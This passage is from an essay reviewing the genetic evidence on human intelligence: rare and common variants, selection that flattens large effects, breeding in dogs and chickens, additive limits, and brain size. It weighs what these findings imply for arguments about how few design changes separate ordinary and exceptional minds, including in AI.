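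Some children may outgrow part of the damage, which could explain why a parent with no obvious difficulties can pass on a mutation that disables a child. Whatever the cause, broken genes explain less of the variation among adults than among small children. Geneticists estimate that all rare protein-coding variants together explain only about 1% of the variance in adults' scores.

### Do damaged genes explain ordinary differences?

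If mutation load explained most of the differences between people, the rarer form of a variant should usually be the harmful one, and variants with larger effects should be rarer. The evidence fits both predictions for the rarest variants but is much less clear for common ones.

| Frequency of the rarer form | Effect per copy | Does the rarer form lower scores? | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
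| Above 1% | Usually a fraction of an IQ point | About as often as it raises them | About 20% |
| Between 0.001% and 1% | Poorly known | Probably more often than not | Poorly known |
| Below 0.001%, in protein-coding DNA | 4.5 to 16 points in the genes found so far | Yes, in all 26 genes | About 1% |

The strongest evidence on the middle row comes from Spain, Pedroso and colleagues (2015). *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation* compared 1,409 Americans from roughly the top 0.03% of ability with 3,253 people from the general population. Among all the variants with even weak signs of an association, the researchers counted how many rarer forms were more frequent in the able group and how many were less frequent.

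The two groups differed in size, which distorts such a count, so the researchers shuffled the group labels 1,000 times to see what chance alone would produce. For variants below 1%, chance would have made 6.4 rarer forms look helpful for each one that looked harmful. The actual figure was 3.4, so a larger share looked harmful than chance would predict. Spain and colleagues could not rule out that differences in ancestry between the groups caused this. Above 1%, they found no significant skew.

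We would expect no skew among common variants if mutation and selection do not control their frequencies. Suppose a change to a single DNA letter arises once in 100 million copies. For mutation and selection to hold it at a frequency of 10%, it would have to reduce the number of children its carriers have by one in ten million. Selection that weak has practically no influence because luck in who has children matters far more. Such a variant may have become common by chance, or because it once helped with something else.

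Most of the known genetic variance comes from these common variants. In whole-genome data from Wainschtein and colleagues, averaged over many traits, variants with frequencies below 1% accounted for about a fifth of the heritability estimated from relatives, and common variants accounted for about two thirds. Rare variants outside protein-coding DNA could therefore add substantially to the 1% in the table, but probably not enough to make rare harmful mutations the main cause of ordinary differences in ability.

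Grace's premise fits the bottom of the intelligence range much better. Spain and colleagues describe two studies of Swedish conscripts, based on about 360,000 pairs of brothers and 9,000 pairs of twins. Very high intelligence ran in families as much as ability in the normal range did. Severe intellectual disability did not, which suggests that it often comes from new mutations that neither parent carries. A broken part may well explain severe disability, but it is a poor explanation of the difference between average and very high intelligence.

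This weakens Alexander's version of the argument as well as Grace's, because he also relied on mutation load to put an average person far below Einstein. Her conclusion can still hold without the premise, though. A car may be slow because hundreds of its settings are slightly off, even if nothing in it is broken. Adjusting them would make the car faster, but that would still be much easier than designing it. AI Impacts is also right, more broadly, that nobody can draw conclusions about AI from human variation without knowing the sources of that variation. If people were becoming cleverer because of new improvements to the brain's architecture, for instance, that would suggest such improvements are not too hard to find.

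Repairing every broken part only restores the original design. But if thousands of settings vary and nobody has the best version of all of them, a person who did might be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

### The search for rare variants that help

A single mutation can lower a person's IQ by 16 points, but the few-change claim requires changes that greatly increase the intelligence of a brain that already works well.

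Researchers have not found a rare variant that reliably raises intelligence by a large amount. Spain and colleagues had a good chance of finding one if it was not too rare. Their high-intelligence group had an average estimated IQ of 176, based on college entrance tests taken at age 12, and a variant that helped people reach this level should have been unusually common among them. They calculated that their study had an 80% chance of detecting a variant that explained 0.15% of the variance in intelligence. For a variant on 1% of chromosomes, that is an effect of about 4 IQ points per copy.

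None of the 70,112 variants tested individually passed the threshold. The strongest, in a gene called PLXNB2, did not have a significant effect in two British samples. Tests that pooled the rare variants in each of 15,686 genes found nothing either. But a variant on only one chromosome in 1,000 would have needed an effect of about 13 points to explain the same 0.15%, so the tests could easily have missed much rarer variants.

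The search by van den Berg and colleagues was more sensitive to very rare variants. It could detect a rise in scores from breaking a gene as easily as a fall. If 150 people carried a damaged copy of a gene, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 7 points. With 20 carriers, it had the same chance of detecting a gain of 18. It found 26 genes in which damage lowers scores and none in which damage raises them. The closest to an exception is CADPS2. People with a truncated copy of this gene went further in education but did no better on the test, and the finding still needs to be repeated in other data.

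These results count against the idea that evolution left a simple brake on intelligence that disabling one gene could release. They are much weaker evidence about mutations that improve a gene. Most random changes that affect a protein make it work worse, and perhaps only one or two possible changes to a gene would improve it. Pooling variants in a gene would not reveal such a rare improvement, because the method selects variants that are likely to do damage.

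A specific improvement would also be extremely hard to find one variant at a time. If the improvement required a change to one particular DNA letter, about 160 people worldwide in each generation would be born with that change as a new mutation, and the chance that UK Biobank included any of them would be around 1%. Even if one did take part and scored 30 points above average, nobody could tell that person apart from the many others who score as high for different reasons. So some mutations with large benefits may exist, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

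### Genes as links in a chain

In *Our Fragile Intellect* (2013), the biologist Gerald Crabtree argued that harmful mutations have probably made people less intelligent. He thought human intelligence depends on thousands of genes that work like links in a chain, so that the failure of any one causes a deficiency, and that mutations have been damaging these genes since selection for intelligence weakened. He offered to bet that an average citizen of Athens in 1000 BC would be among the brightest people we know if they appeared today.

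Crabtree used the X chromosome to estimate how many genes are necessary for normal intelligence. Men have only one X, so a man with a damaged gene there has no second copy to make up for it. Mutations in about 215 of the chromosome's 818 protein-coding genes, or about a quarter, cause intellectual or emotional disability. A stricter count includes only the 86 of these that researchers had studied in detail, about a tenth of the chromosome's genes. If the rest of the genome is similar, the total is between 2,000 and 5,000 genes.

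He then assumed that each gene has one harmful mutation in 100,000 generations, the same rate as in the example above. With 2,000 to 5,000 genes, between one child in 50 and one in 20 would be born with a new mutation that affects the mind. Over 3,000 years, or about 120 generations, every family line would probably have accumulated at least two of these mutations.

Inbreeding provides some evidence that people carry hidden harmful mutations. The child of a brother and sister inherits two identical copies of about a quarter of the genome, and any mutation in that quarter has no intact copy to compensate for it. Crabtree cites scattered reports that between a quarter and a half of such children have an intellectual disability, which he thinks is roughly what one would expect if each person carried two or three hidden harmful mutations. There are few such reports, and doctors are more likely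 to hear of these families when a child is unwell, so the true proportion may be lower.

The X chromosome and inbreeding reports both concern people who have no working copy of a gene, but most people with a damaged gene still have one good copy. Crabtree argues that the good copy protects the brain less than one might think, because stray pieces of DNA and chromosome errors can knock it out in some neurons as the brain develops. If he is right, people with a single damaged copy should show some harm, and sequencing studies have now measured the effect directly. If damage to each of 2,000 genes lowered a carrier's IQ by 4.5 points and settled at the frequency in the example, it would explain 36% of the variance in IQ, but all rare protein-coding variants together are estimated to explain only about 1%.

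Selection could keep these mutations much rarer than in the example, but to bring 36% down to 1%, each damaged copy would have to reduce its carrier's number of children by about a third. That would be hard for Crabtree to argue, since he claims that selection has become weak. It seems more likely that, for most of the genes on his list, damage to only one copy does little harm. If so, the brain tolerates damage better than a chain does, and his estimate of how fast people are declining is probably much too high.

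His count of genes is more plausible than his forecast. It fits the evidence that very many genes contribute to intelligence. If they really were links in a chain, strengthening one would achieve little while the others stayed the same. But he identified these genes by what happens when they fail, which is poor evidence of what would improve a working brain.

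## Why selection hides large effects, and what breeding reveals

Sequencing studies have found rare mutations that greatly lower intelligence, but none that greatly raise it. Perhaps no single change could, but natural selection tends to remove large effects in either direction from the variation between people, so intelligence would look polygenic even if large single improvements were possible.

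### What happens to a variant with a large effect

The idea that many small factors add up to smooth differences is much older than DNA sequencing. In the early 1900s, followers of Gregor Mendel studied traits that come in distinct types, such as pea colour. Their opponents measured traits such as height and doubted that Mendel's rules could explain them. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) describes how the statistician Ronald Fisher settled the dispute in 1918. He showed that if many genes affect a trait and chance decides which forms a child inherits, the trait will follow a bell curve.

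A trait can follow something close to a bell curve with only a few genes. With ten variants at a frequency of 50%, people have between 0 and 20 helpful copies, and most have close to 10. Fisher's infinitesimal model is the limiting case, in which a vast number of genes each have almost no effect. Plant and animal breeders used it successfully for decades without knowing how many genes mattered. Human geneticists greatly underestimated how many did. In 1999, a study of siblings with autism concluded that there must be perhaps 15 or more relevant loci, which seemed strikingly high at the time.

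Selection can explain much of why the effects are so small, which Fisher's model doesn't explain. Suppose a new mutation greatly improves the brain, and each copy gives its carriers 1% more children. About 98% of such mutations still disappear by chance in their first generations. One that survives takes about 900 generations, or 26,000 years, to go from 1% of all copies to 99%. It can cause much of the difference between people only during that rise, because hardly anyone has it before and nearly everyone has it afterwards. Since 26,000 years is a short time in human evolution, we would need luck to find such a variant while it is spreading by scanning today's population.

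A strongly harmful variant stays rare because selection removes it about as fast as mutation creates it. Even a variant that raises intelligence can be harmful, because one variant can affect several traits (pleiotropy). It may also push birth weight or blood pressure away from its best value. For many traits an intermediate value is best; very small and very large babies both do worse, for example. Selection towards such a value is called stabilizing selection.

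*A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* (Simons, Bullaughey and colleagues, 2018) models stabilizing selection acting on many traits at once. In the model, variants with large effects on one trait tend to have large effects overall, so selection works against them whether they raise or lower the trait. The strength of selection rises with the square of the effect, so a variant with ten times the effect faces a hundred times the selection, which keeps it about a hundred times as rare.

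This limits how much any one variant can contribute to the differences between people. Suppose a variant that changes IQ by one point per copy has a frequency of 1%. It adds about 2 × 0.01 × 1² = 0.02 to the variance. A variant that changes IQ by ten points per copy would have a frequency of 0.01% and add about 2 × 0.0001 × 10² = 0.02, the same amount. An association study detects variants by their share of the variance, so the second would be no easier to detect than the first, and many studies would exclude it because it is so rare.

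Human traits fit the general pattern. According to the review *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation*, studies consistently find that variants with larger effects are rarer. This would not happen if the traits were unrelated to survival or reproduction.

### How much selection flattens the picture

O'Connor, Schoech and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection*, call this process flattening. They suspected that a fairly small number of genes strongly affect most traits, but that selection removes the mutations with large effects in those genes and leaves thousands of weak variants elsewhere.

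To test this, O'Connor and colleagues needed a measure of how evenly heritability is spread. Suppose 100 variants affect a trait. Four of them each account for a sixth of the heritability, and the other 96 share the remaining third. The measure would give this trait an effective number of about nine variants, because most of the heritability comes from just four. If all 100 had similar effects, the effective number would be close to 100.

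The analysis covered 33 traits and diseases, with data from 361,000 people on average. The effective number of common variants ranged from about ten for red hair to about 32,000 for number of children. It was about 3,600 for height and 12,000 for having a college degree, the closest proxy for intelligence in the data.

If selection causes flattening, heritability should be less evenly spread among rarer variants, since selection allows them larger effects. O'Connor and colleagues compared variants with frequencies above 5% to those between 0.5% and 5% in the 15 traits that had enough data. After adjusting for the number of variants in each group, they found that heritability was about four times more evenly spread among the common ones. They know of no explanation for this other than selection.

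New mutations, which selection has not yet filtered, should be even less polygenic. Association studies can't measure them, so O'Connor and colleagues used models. In one, 5% of genes have effects ten times as large as the rest, and selection acts most strongly on those genes. The model reproduces the fourfold difference between common and less common variants, and its new mutations are about 30 times less polygenic than its common variants. When the researchers added a few genes with effects a hundred times as large, the figure rose from 30 to about 600, but the fourfold difference stayed the same. The real data are therefore consistent with either figure.

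If these ratios held for having a college degree, the effective number would fall from 12,000 to somewhere between 20 and 400. Twenty is close to the "handful" in the few-change claim, but most new mutations that matter are harmful, so these would be 20 places where a mutation can do serious damage rather than bring a large improvement.

### A pattern that most traits share

Selection explains why variants with large effects are scarce, but not why so many parts of the genome have any effect. Boyle and colleagues estimated that 62% of common variants are associated with height, mostly because they lie near a variant that affects it. Even so, more than 100,000 variants seem to affect height themselves. A typical variant is associated with a height difference of 0.14 millimetres, a tenth of the typical difference for variants that pass the significance threshold.

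Estimates of how many variants affect a trait depend heavily on how one counts the weak ones. The MiXeR estimate for height, about 9,400 variants, is far below the figure of 100,000 because it leaves out the weakest variants. O'Connor's effective number of 3,600 gives the most weight to the strongest.

Boyle and colleagues explain the huge number with their omnigenic model. They suppose a modest number of core genes affect a trait directly. But genes regulate one another in dense networks, so any gene active in the relevant cells is probably only a few steps from a core gene. A change in the activity of one of these peripheral genes will slightly change what the core genes do. Peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by a hundred to one, so together they can account for most of the heritability.

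Evidence from schizophrenia gives the idea some support. Studies of rare mutations repeatedly point to genes that work at the synapses. The first 108 loci from association studies included a few such genes, but no functional category stood out overall. Genes active in many tissues, including the brain, explained more of the heritability in total than genes active mainly in the brain. Liu, Li and Pritchard later formalized the idea in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (2019).

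In the interview *Challenges in understanding common disease*, a researcher with a background in quantitative genetics did not "quite understand the fuss" about the model, since geneticists had known for years that common diseases are polygenic and pleiotropic. Boyle and colleagues allow that some diseases may have no core genes. The model is therefore a possible explanation of the scan results, and nobody has yet listed the core genes for intelligence.

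If the model is right, though, the roughly 10,900 variants that affect cognitive performance could all act through a much smaller number of mechanisms. This possibility weakens the argument that intelligence must consist of many tools, as Hanson suggests, because differences in it are polygenic. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* reports that even the level of urate, a single waste product in the blood, is hugely polygenic, which doesn't mean that urate has thousands of separate components.

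In *Simple scaling laws control the genetic architectures of human complex traits* (2025), Simons, Mostafavi and colleagues fitted the stabilizing-selection model to 95 traits, including height, lung function and blood calcium. They found that the strength of selection on new mutations has nearly the same distribution for all of them. The traits differ mainly in target size, which is the number of DNA letters that would affect the trait if they mutated, and in heritability per letter of that target.

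Height had 1,533 significant variants, and plateletcrit, the share of blood volume that platelets take up, had 648. The estimated target for height is about 30 million letters, three times as large as plateletcrit's, but height's heritability is also more than twice as high, so the two traits have about the same heritability per letter. As the model predicts, their significant variants have almost identical distributions of frequency and effect size. When Simons and colleagues corrected for differences in heritability per letter, the distributions for the other traits looked much the same too.

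They also checked the model against evidence they had not used to fit it. Selection removes harmful variants before they get old, so variants that affect a trait should be younger than neutral ones of the same frequency. The model predicted the ages well. The typical significant variant is about 137,000 years old, compared with 594,000 years for its neutral counterparts.

The model doesn't fit perfectly. Some statistically significant differences between traits remain, and 15 variants have larger effects than it predicts. The best known is near the gene FTO and affects body weight. Simons and colleagues suggest that such variants may have unusually few side effects, or that selection favoured them at some point. A common variant with a fairly large effect is therefore possible, but the scans have found nothing comparable for intelligence.

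Only one of the 95 traits was behavioural, so the model might not have applied to the brain. *Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints* (Zhu, Simons and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 151 measured traits and 13 diseases. It classed 54 of these as brain-related, including the fluid intelligence score from UK Biobank. Mutations in about 1.3% of the genome, or 40 million letters, can affect the typical brain-related trait, compared with 0.27% for the others. The variants that affect brain-related traits are also under stronger selection, so those that remain common have even smaller effects.

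Selection may not be acting on intelligence itself. Zhu and colleagues point out that the same variants may disturb some more basic part of brain development, and selection may be acting against that instead. In either case, the model predicts small effects for almost any trait, so they reveal little about how intelligence works. The large target is more informative because it suggests that the brain depends on an unusually large part of the genome. That fits Hanson's view, but an omnigenic network with a small core could also produce a large target.

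### Shared machinery and surface froth

Yudkowsky also uses selection to explain why people differ so little in design. He argues that all humans share the same complex machinery, and that their genetic differences are a "surface froth" of independent variations.

The argument depends on how evolution builds adaptations whose parts only work together. Suppose an adaptation has six parts, each from a different gene, and is useless unless all six are present. If each part is present in 10% of individuals, only one individual in a million has all six. The other carriers gain nothing from the parts they have, so selection favours almost none of them. Even an individual with all six will rarely pass on the whole set.

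Evolution can build such an adaptation only if each part is useful when it first appears. Gene A spreads because it helps by itself. Once nearly everyone has A, a gene B that helps only in the presence of A can spread too. A later version of A may then come to depend on B. After many such steps, the adaptation may fail if any part is missing, but by then every part is nearly universal.

A variant that other genes depend on can't stay at 50% frequency for long, because those genes would be without it about half the time. The variants that stay at intermediate frequencies mostly work about equally well on any genetic background. This fits the finding that the effects of common variants on test scores are roughly additive.

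This is a good argument for part of the small-distance claim. Einstein could not have had a complicated new brain structure that depended on dozens of genes other people lack, because he had no way of inheriting them all together. The argument doesn't support the few-change claim, since the froth may consist of any number of variations. It also gives a reason to distrust conclusions about the machinery drawn from studies of the froth, since some parts of the machinery may have brought large gains when they first spread.

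The argument also doesn't mean that an independent variation must be small. A single change to a growth hormone can make the whole body larger while every organ still fits together. Body size is therefore a useful test of how well selection can hide large effects.

### Body size in people and dogs

Human height is one of the most polygenic traits studied, but some changes have large effects on it. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* gives the example of mutations in the gene ACAN, which usually make people short whatever other variants they carry. Such mutations are rare, so they explain little of the variation in height. Children who lack growth hormone also remain very short without treatment. Some genes and hormones evidently affect height strongly, but a scan for common variants gives little sign of how strongly.

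The largest dog breeds weigh about 40 times as much as the smallest. *Whole genome sequencing of canids reveals genomic regions under selection* reports that variants in 14 genes account for as much as 95% of the differences in weight between breeds. *Dog10K*, which describes an international project to sequence dog genomes, reports that six genes account for 46% to 52% of the differences in weight between breeds under 41 kilograms.

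One of the six is IGF1, the gene for a growth factor. Researchers first found the region by comparing X-rays of more than 500 Portuguese water dogs with the dogs' DNA. They then looked at 14 small breeds, including Pekingese and toy poodles. According to *Canine Morphology*, all the small dogs shared one version of the DNA around IGF1, so breeders had probably selected the same ancestral mutation repeatedly. Dogs with two copies of the small form weigh 13 kilograms on average.

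A variant in the gene LCORL does the opposite. It is on 68% of chromosomes in breeds over 41 kilograms, 1% in medium-sized breeds and none in small ones. The researchers found it on about 10% of chromosomes in village dogs, which breed without much human control, but not in wild relatives such as wolves.

Size differences involve 14 genes in dogs and thousands in humans because the two species have different histories of selection, rather than because their biology is so different. *Analysis of large versus small dogs reveals three genes* notes that most modern breeds are less than 300 years old, and that breeders created them by selecting for strict standards within isolated populations.

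A breeder who wants a visible change quickly will mostly select variants with large effects. Suppose only the heaviest 20% of dogs have puppies. A variant that adds half a standard deviation of weight per copy would go from 1% to 99% in about 14 generations. One that adds a hundredth of a standard deviation would take about 650. At three years per generation, the first would take about 40 years and the second about 2,000, so 300 years of breeding is only enough for the first.

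Breeders also protect dogs from the consequences of extreme traits. A wolf the size of a chihuahua would soon starve, but owners feed their chihuahuas. This largely removes the stabilizing selection that keeps variants with large effects rare in the wild. Because breeders select for opposite extremes in different breeds, a variant can be almost universal in one breed and absent from another, which makes its effect very easy to detect.

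The 95% figure makes the genetics of size look simpler than they are. It describes the average weights of breeds, so it leaves out differences between dogs of the same breed, where many weaker variants may matter. Breeds also share ancestors, so an effect attributed to one variant can partly come from others inherited with it. Still, a wolf population with no history of selective breeding would have given little hint that 14 genes could have such large effects on size.

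A few changes can therefore have a large effect on a trait that looks highly polygenic in an ordinary population. But a larger dog mostly has more of the same tissue, and nobody knows whether a similarly simple change could raise intelligence. Increasing brain size is the obvious candidate, and researchers have bred fish for larger brains to test it.

### What breeders did with chickens

Chicken breeders achieved changes almost as dramatic without depending on a few strong variants. Researchers at the University of Alberta raised meat chickens from 1957, 1978 and 2005 lines on the same feed. At eight weeks, the birds averaged about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms. If the standard deviation in 1957 was around 100 grams, a plausible value for birds of that size, the average rose by more than 30 standard deviations in 48 years, to a weight that no chicken in the original flock would have come close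 to.

This is possible because small shifts at many variants add up. Boyle and colleagues illustrate this with height. If 100,000 variants each add 0.15 millimetres per copy, and the taller form of each becomes half a percentage point more common, average height rises by 2 × 100,000 × 0.005 × 0.15 millimetres, or 15 centimetres. None of these variants has to become universal, and the change at any one of them would be hardly noticeable.

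Fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure, and breeders have to restrict the parent birds' feed to keep them healthy enough to reproduce. A wild bird with the same genes would do badly, which is why natural selection had left so much room for faster growth.

### How far many small effects could reach

The physicist Stephen Hsu applied the same reasoning to human intelligence. Suppose *n* variants affect it, each with a frequency of one half, and each helpful copy adds *a* IQ points. The average person then has *n* of the 2*n* possible helpful copies, so someone with all of them would score *na* points above average.

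Each variant contributes *a*²/2 to the variance, so the genetic standard deviation is *a*√(*n*/2). The best combination is *na* above the mean, or √(2*n*) genetic standard deviations. A genetic standard deviation is √*h*² times an ordinary one, where *h*² is heritability, so the best combination is √(2*nh*²) ordinary standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 variants and a heritability of 0.5, that is 100 standard deviations, or 1,500 IQ points.

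Nobody has come close to this combination. The chance of being born with it is one in a number with more than 6,000 digits. A person four genetic standard deviations above average has only about 283 more helpful copies than the average person, and could still gain more than 9,700 others.

Hsu's inputs are open to dispute, especially heritability. The blog post *Is missing heritability actually missing?* argues that twin studies' estimates of 50% to 80% for IQ are far too high, and that the 11% to 17% found by comparing DNA within families is a better estimate. Wainschtein and colleagues got 33% for the fluid intelligence score using whole genomes, but their method could not fully remove the influence of family background. Because the formula uses the square root of heritability, even low values allow large gains in intelligence.

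| Number of variants | Heritability | Best combination, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 81 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 17 |

The assumption of equal effects matters somewhat less. If the effects follow a bell curve, the first figure in the table falls from 100 to about 80. Unequal frequencies can raise the figure, because there is more to gain from a helpful variant when few people have it.

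Taken at face value, the calculation strongly supports the small-distance claim. Ten thousand single-letter changes are a tiny part of the genome's three billion letters, and each already exists in some people. The few-change claim doesn't follow, though, because with Hsu's numbers each copy adds 0.15 IQ points, so five well-chosen changes would add less than one point.

### Objections to Hsu's calculation

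IQ scores only rank people, so an IQ of 1,600 has no clear meaning. Hsu's figure is better read as describing how many helpful variants people lack. Whether combining those variants in one person would produce an extraordinary mind depends mainly on whether their effects keep adding up.

Within the ordinary range, genetic effects seem to add up. The basketball player Shawn Bradley is 7 feet 6 inches tall, and his polygenic score for height is more than four standard deviations above average, so an additive score can identify at least some extreme cases. But almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short distance. Suppose each further genetic gain helps a little less than the one before, and the benefit peaks at 20 standard deviations. Someone at three standard deviations would fall short of the additive prediction by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers could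 easily miss. Yet the highest possible gain would be ten standard deviations instead of 100.

There are already signs that the effects of genetic variants don't always add together. Zhu and colleagues noticed that the same variants seem to affect body weight more in heavy people than in light ones, and suggest that other genes or the environment could be responsible. Such a pattern would be harder to find for intelligence because test makers adjust IQ scores to fit a bell curve, which can hide differences in a variant's effect between high and low scorers.

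The chickens show that breeders can sometimes shift a trait by 30 standard deviations without reaching a limit. But wild chickens were under no pressure to become as heavy as possible, whereas natural selection may already have used up the easy gains in human intelligence. Breeding cheetahs to run faster might be a better comparison. However, people still differ at thousands of common variants, and the rarer forms raise scores about as often as they lower them, which is hard to explain if selection had already pushed intelligence to its limit. Abstract reasoning may also have mattered less to hunter-gatherers than it does on a modern test.

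Pleiotropy is a more serious problem, although its size depends on how the side effects are distributed. If the 10,000 variants also affect another trait in random directions, most of these side effects cancel out, and a person with every IQ-raising copy would typically be only about 1.4 genetic standard deviations from average in that trait. But if the two traits have a genetic correlation of just 0.1, the side effects cancel less completely, and the shift is about 14 genetic standard deviations. For blood pressure or the risk of a psychiatric disorder, that could be disastrous. The correlations that Londono-Correa and colleagues found with psychiatric conditions make this a real concern.

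One could try to avoid this by choosing only variants without harmful side effects, or by combining variants whose side effects offset each other. Either approach would reduce the possible gain and require good estimates of each variant's effect on every important trait. Researchers don't have such estimates even for intelligence alone.

Gene editors often don't know which variants to change. A scan may narrow an effect down to four neighbouring variants without showing which one is responsible. If all four are equally likely, changing one gives a quarter of the benefit on average. Changing all four gives the full benefit, but it takes four times as many edits and risks side effects from the three that do nothing for intelligence. Breeders avoid this problem because they select whole animals. When they select for faster growth, the variants responsible are passed on with the rest of the DNA.

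## Brain size within and between species

A very large effect of brain size on intelligence would show that one simple quantity can matter a great deal, and that much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans might have needed little redesign. But it would not prove that a few design changes could produce large AI gains, because enlarging a brain does not in itself change its architecture.

### What brain scans show

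The first study to compare test scores with brain volume measured by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) appeared in 1991. It covered 40 college students and reported a correlation of 0.51, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Estimates fell as samples grew. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples totaling more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24.

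The result of such a pooled analysis depends on how the analyst selects and averages the studies, so Pietschnig and colleagues calculated it for 432 reasonable combinations of choices. Most gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s, and the extremes were 0.10 and 0.37. Selective reporting seems to have raised the estimates somewhat, since published correlations tended to be higher than unpublished ones, but crude tests lower them. Among healthy people, the correlation was 0.31 in studies with excellent measures of *g* and 0.19 in studies with good ones.

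*Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 13,608 UK Biobank participants, with the analysis registered in advance to avoid selective reporting. After adjustment for sex, age, height, socioeconomic status and genetic ancestry, brain volume correlated at 0.19 with the fluid intelligence score and 0.12 with education. The fluid intelligence test is short and noisy, and correcting for that noise would raise the first correlation to roughly 0.24. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) estimated *g* from four tests instead of one and found a correlation of 0.276 with brain volume in up to 18,426 people. Both studies used the same database, so they aren't independent confirmations.

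A correlation of 0.25 means that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger score 3.75 IQ points higher on average. Brain size accounts for about 6% of the variance in scores. Of two people chosen at random, the one with the larger brain has the higher IQ about 58% of the time.

Intelligence depends on more than brain volume. Cox and colleagues note that men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 standard deviations, but that the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. If each standard deviation of volume added 3.75 IQ points, men would score about five points higher on average. Either other features of the brain make up for the difference in volume, or some of the extra volume doesn't raise test scores.

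### Does a larger brain cause higher scores?

A well-fed child may grow a larger brain and also do better at school for reasons unrelated to brain size. Comparing siblings rules out many such explanations for a link between brain size and intelligence. Early sibling studies, with fewer than 100 people each, found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) used much larger samples. Among 1,022 people with brain scans, the correlation between brain size and intelligence within families was 0.18 after correction for measurement error. Among 2,698 others, with head circumference used as a proxy for brain size, it was 0.19.

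Even siblings can differ in illness or nutrition, and mental activity might conceivably enlarge the brain, so genetic data offer a further check. If size raises intelligence, any variant that enlarges the brain should also raise test scores, but a variant could raise scores in some other way without enlarging the brain. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020) reported this asymmetry in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*. They identified 24 independent variants associated with brain volume in the genomes of 47,316 people. In Savage's data, all 24 affected intelligence in the same direction as brain volume. Only 62% of the 243 strongest variants for intelligence affected brain volume in the same direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

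The case is weaker than it looks from these numbers. According to a review by Lee and Morris (2025), the match becomes less impressive when larger genome scans add more brain-size variants. Lee and Morris still think the link is probably causal, but they suspect that total volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. Jansen and colleagues also tried to estimate the causal effect directly, and found that brain volume affected intelligence about as much as intelligence affected brain volume. Their method assumes that no variant affects the two traits separately, which is doubtful because variants so often affect several traits.

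The genetic correlation between brain size and intelligence shows how much of the genetics of intelligence could work through size. A genetic correlation measures how closely the genetic influences on two traits match, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), or −1 if they are exactly opposed. Discussions of brain size and intelligence sometimes cite a figure of about 0.4. It probably comes from Lee and colleagues, who reported 0.41 for brain size and years of education, not intelligence, using only about 10,000 measurements of head size. *Morphometric traits predict educational attainment independently of socioeconomic background* reports other estimates for education ranging from 0.14 to 0.44, and Jansen's larger sample gave 0.22.

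Jansen and colleagues estimated a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain size and intelligence itself. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives 0.23 for total brain volume and 0.27 for the volume inside the skull. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance two traits have in common, so 0.24 corresponds to about 6%, which leaves about 94% of the genetic variance in intelligence unrelated to genetic differences in brain size. Even the mistaken figure of 0.4 would leave 84%. Most of the genetic differences in ability must work through something other than overall size, such as how neurons connect or how well they function.

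Brain size is polygenic. *Thirty novel sequence variants impacting human intracranial volume* describes a scan of 79,174 people that found 64 variants associated with the volume inside the skull. Together, these variants explained only 5% of the differences in that volume. Single mutations can greatly enlarge the brain, but the known examples are not encouraging. Rare mutations in PTEN and AKT3, two of the genes that Jansen and colleagues linked to brain volume, cause disorders with an abnormally large head or brain. These disorders commonly involve abnormal brain development, and many of the people affected have intellectual disabilities.

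### What tripling the brain might do

A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Variation among people covers only a small part of that range, but we can ask what would happen if the relationship between brain size and intelligence among people stayed linear across all of it.

In the sample that Cox and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of brain volume was 9.5% of the average, or roughly 10%. Suppose each 10% increase in volume adds 0.25 standard deviations of IQ. Tripling the volume takes about 11.5 such increases, because 1.1^11.5 ≈ 3. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, the gain would be 11.5 × 0.25 × 15, or about 43 points.

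The answer depends on how we extrapolate the trend. If each step adds a tenth of the original brain size instead of a tenth of the current size, tripling takes 20 steps and the gain is 75 points. We can't determine which version is right from ordinary brains, because the two hardly differ over a range of about 20%. The sibling correlation of 0.18 may be a better guide to cause and effect, and it gives lower estimates.

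| Gain in IQ per standard deviation of brain size | Each step multiplies the brain by 1.1 | Each step adds 10% of the original brain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 43 points | 75 points |
| 0.18 standard deviations | 31 points | 54 points |

The 10% figure is also for men and women combined, which widens the spread. Within one sex, the standard deviation is closer to 8%, which raises the main estimate from 43 points to about 54.

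The line may not extend that far, for several reasons. Nobody in these studies had a brain near three times the average size. In a brain three times as large with the same shape, signals between distant regions would have to travel 44% further, and the longer connections would take up more space. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so tripling its size would raise the body's total consumption by about 40% if each gram of tissue used as much as before. Disorders of brain overgrowth also show that a larger brain doesn't automatically develop properly.

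The line could also underestimate the effect of extra tissue. If intelligence depends on the number of neurons in certain regions, total volume measures that number only roughly, and adding neurons in those regions might help more than the correlation implies.

If the line does extend, tripling brain size would raise an average person to a level that about one in 500 people reach. That is a large effect, but far larger differences in achievement occur between people with brains of similar size. Yudkowsky points out that John von Neumann apparently didn't need a brain even twice as large as average. Yudkowsky also says that a 25% larger brain can't automatically produce superintelligence, because some living people already have brains that large.

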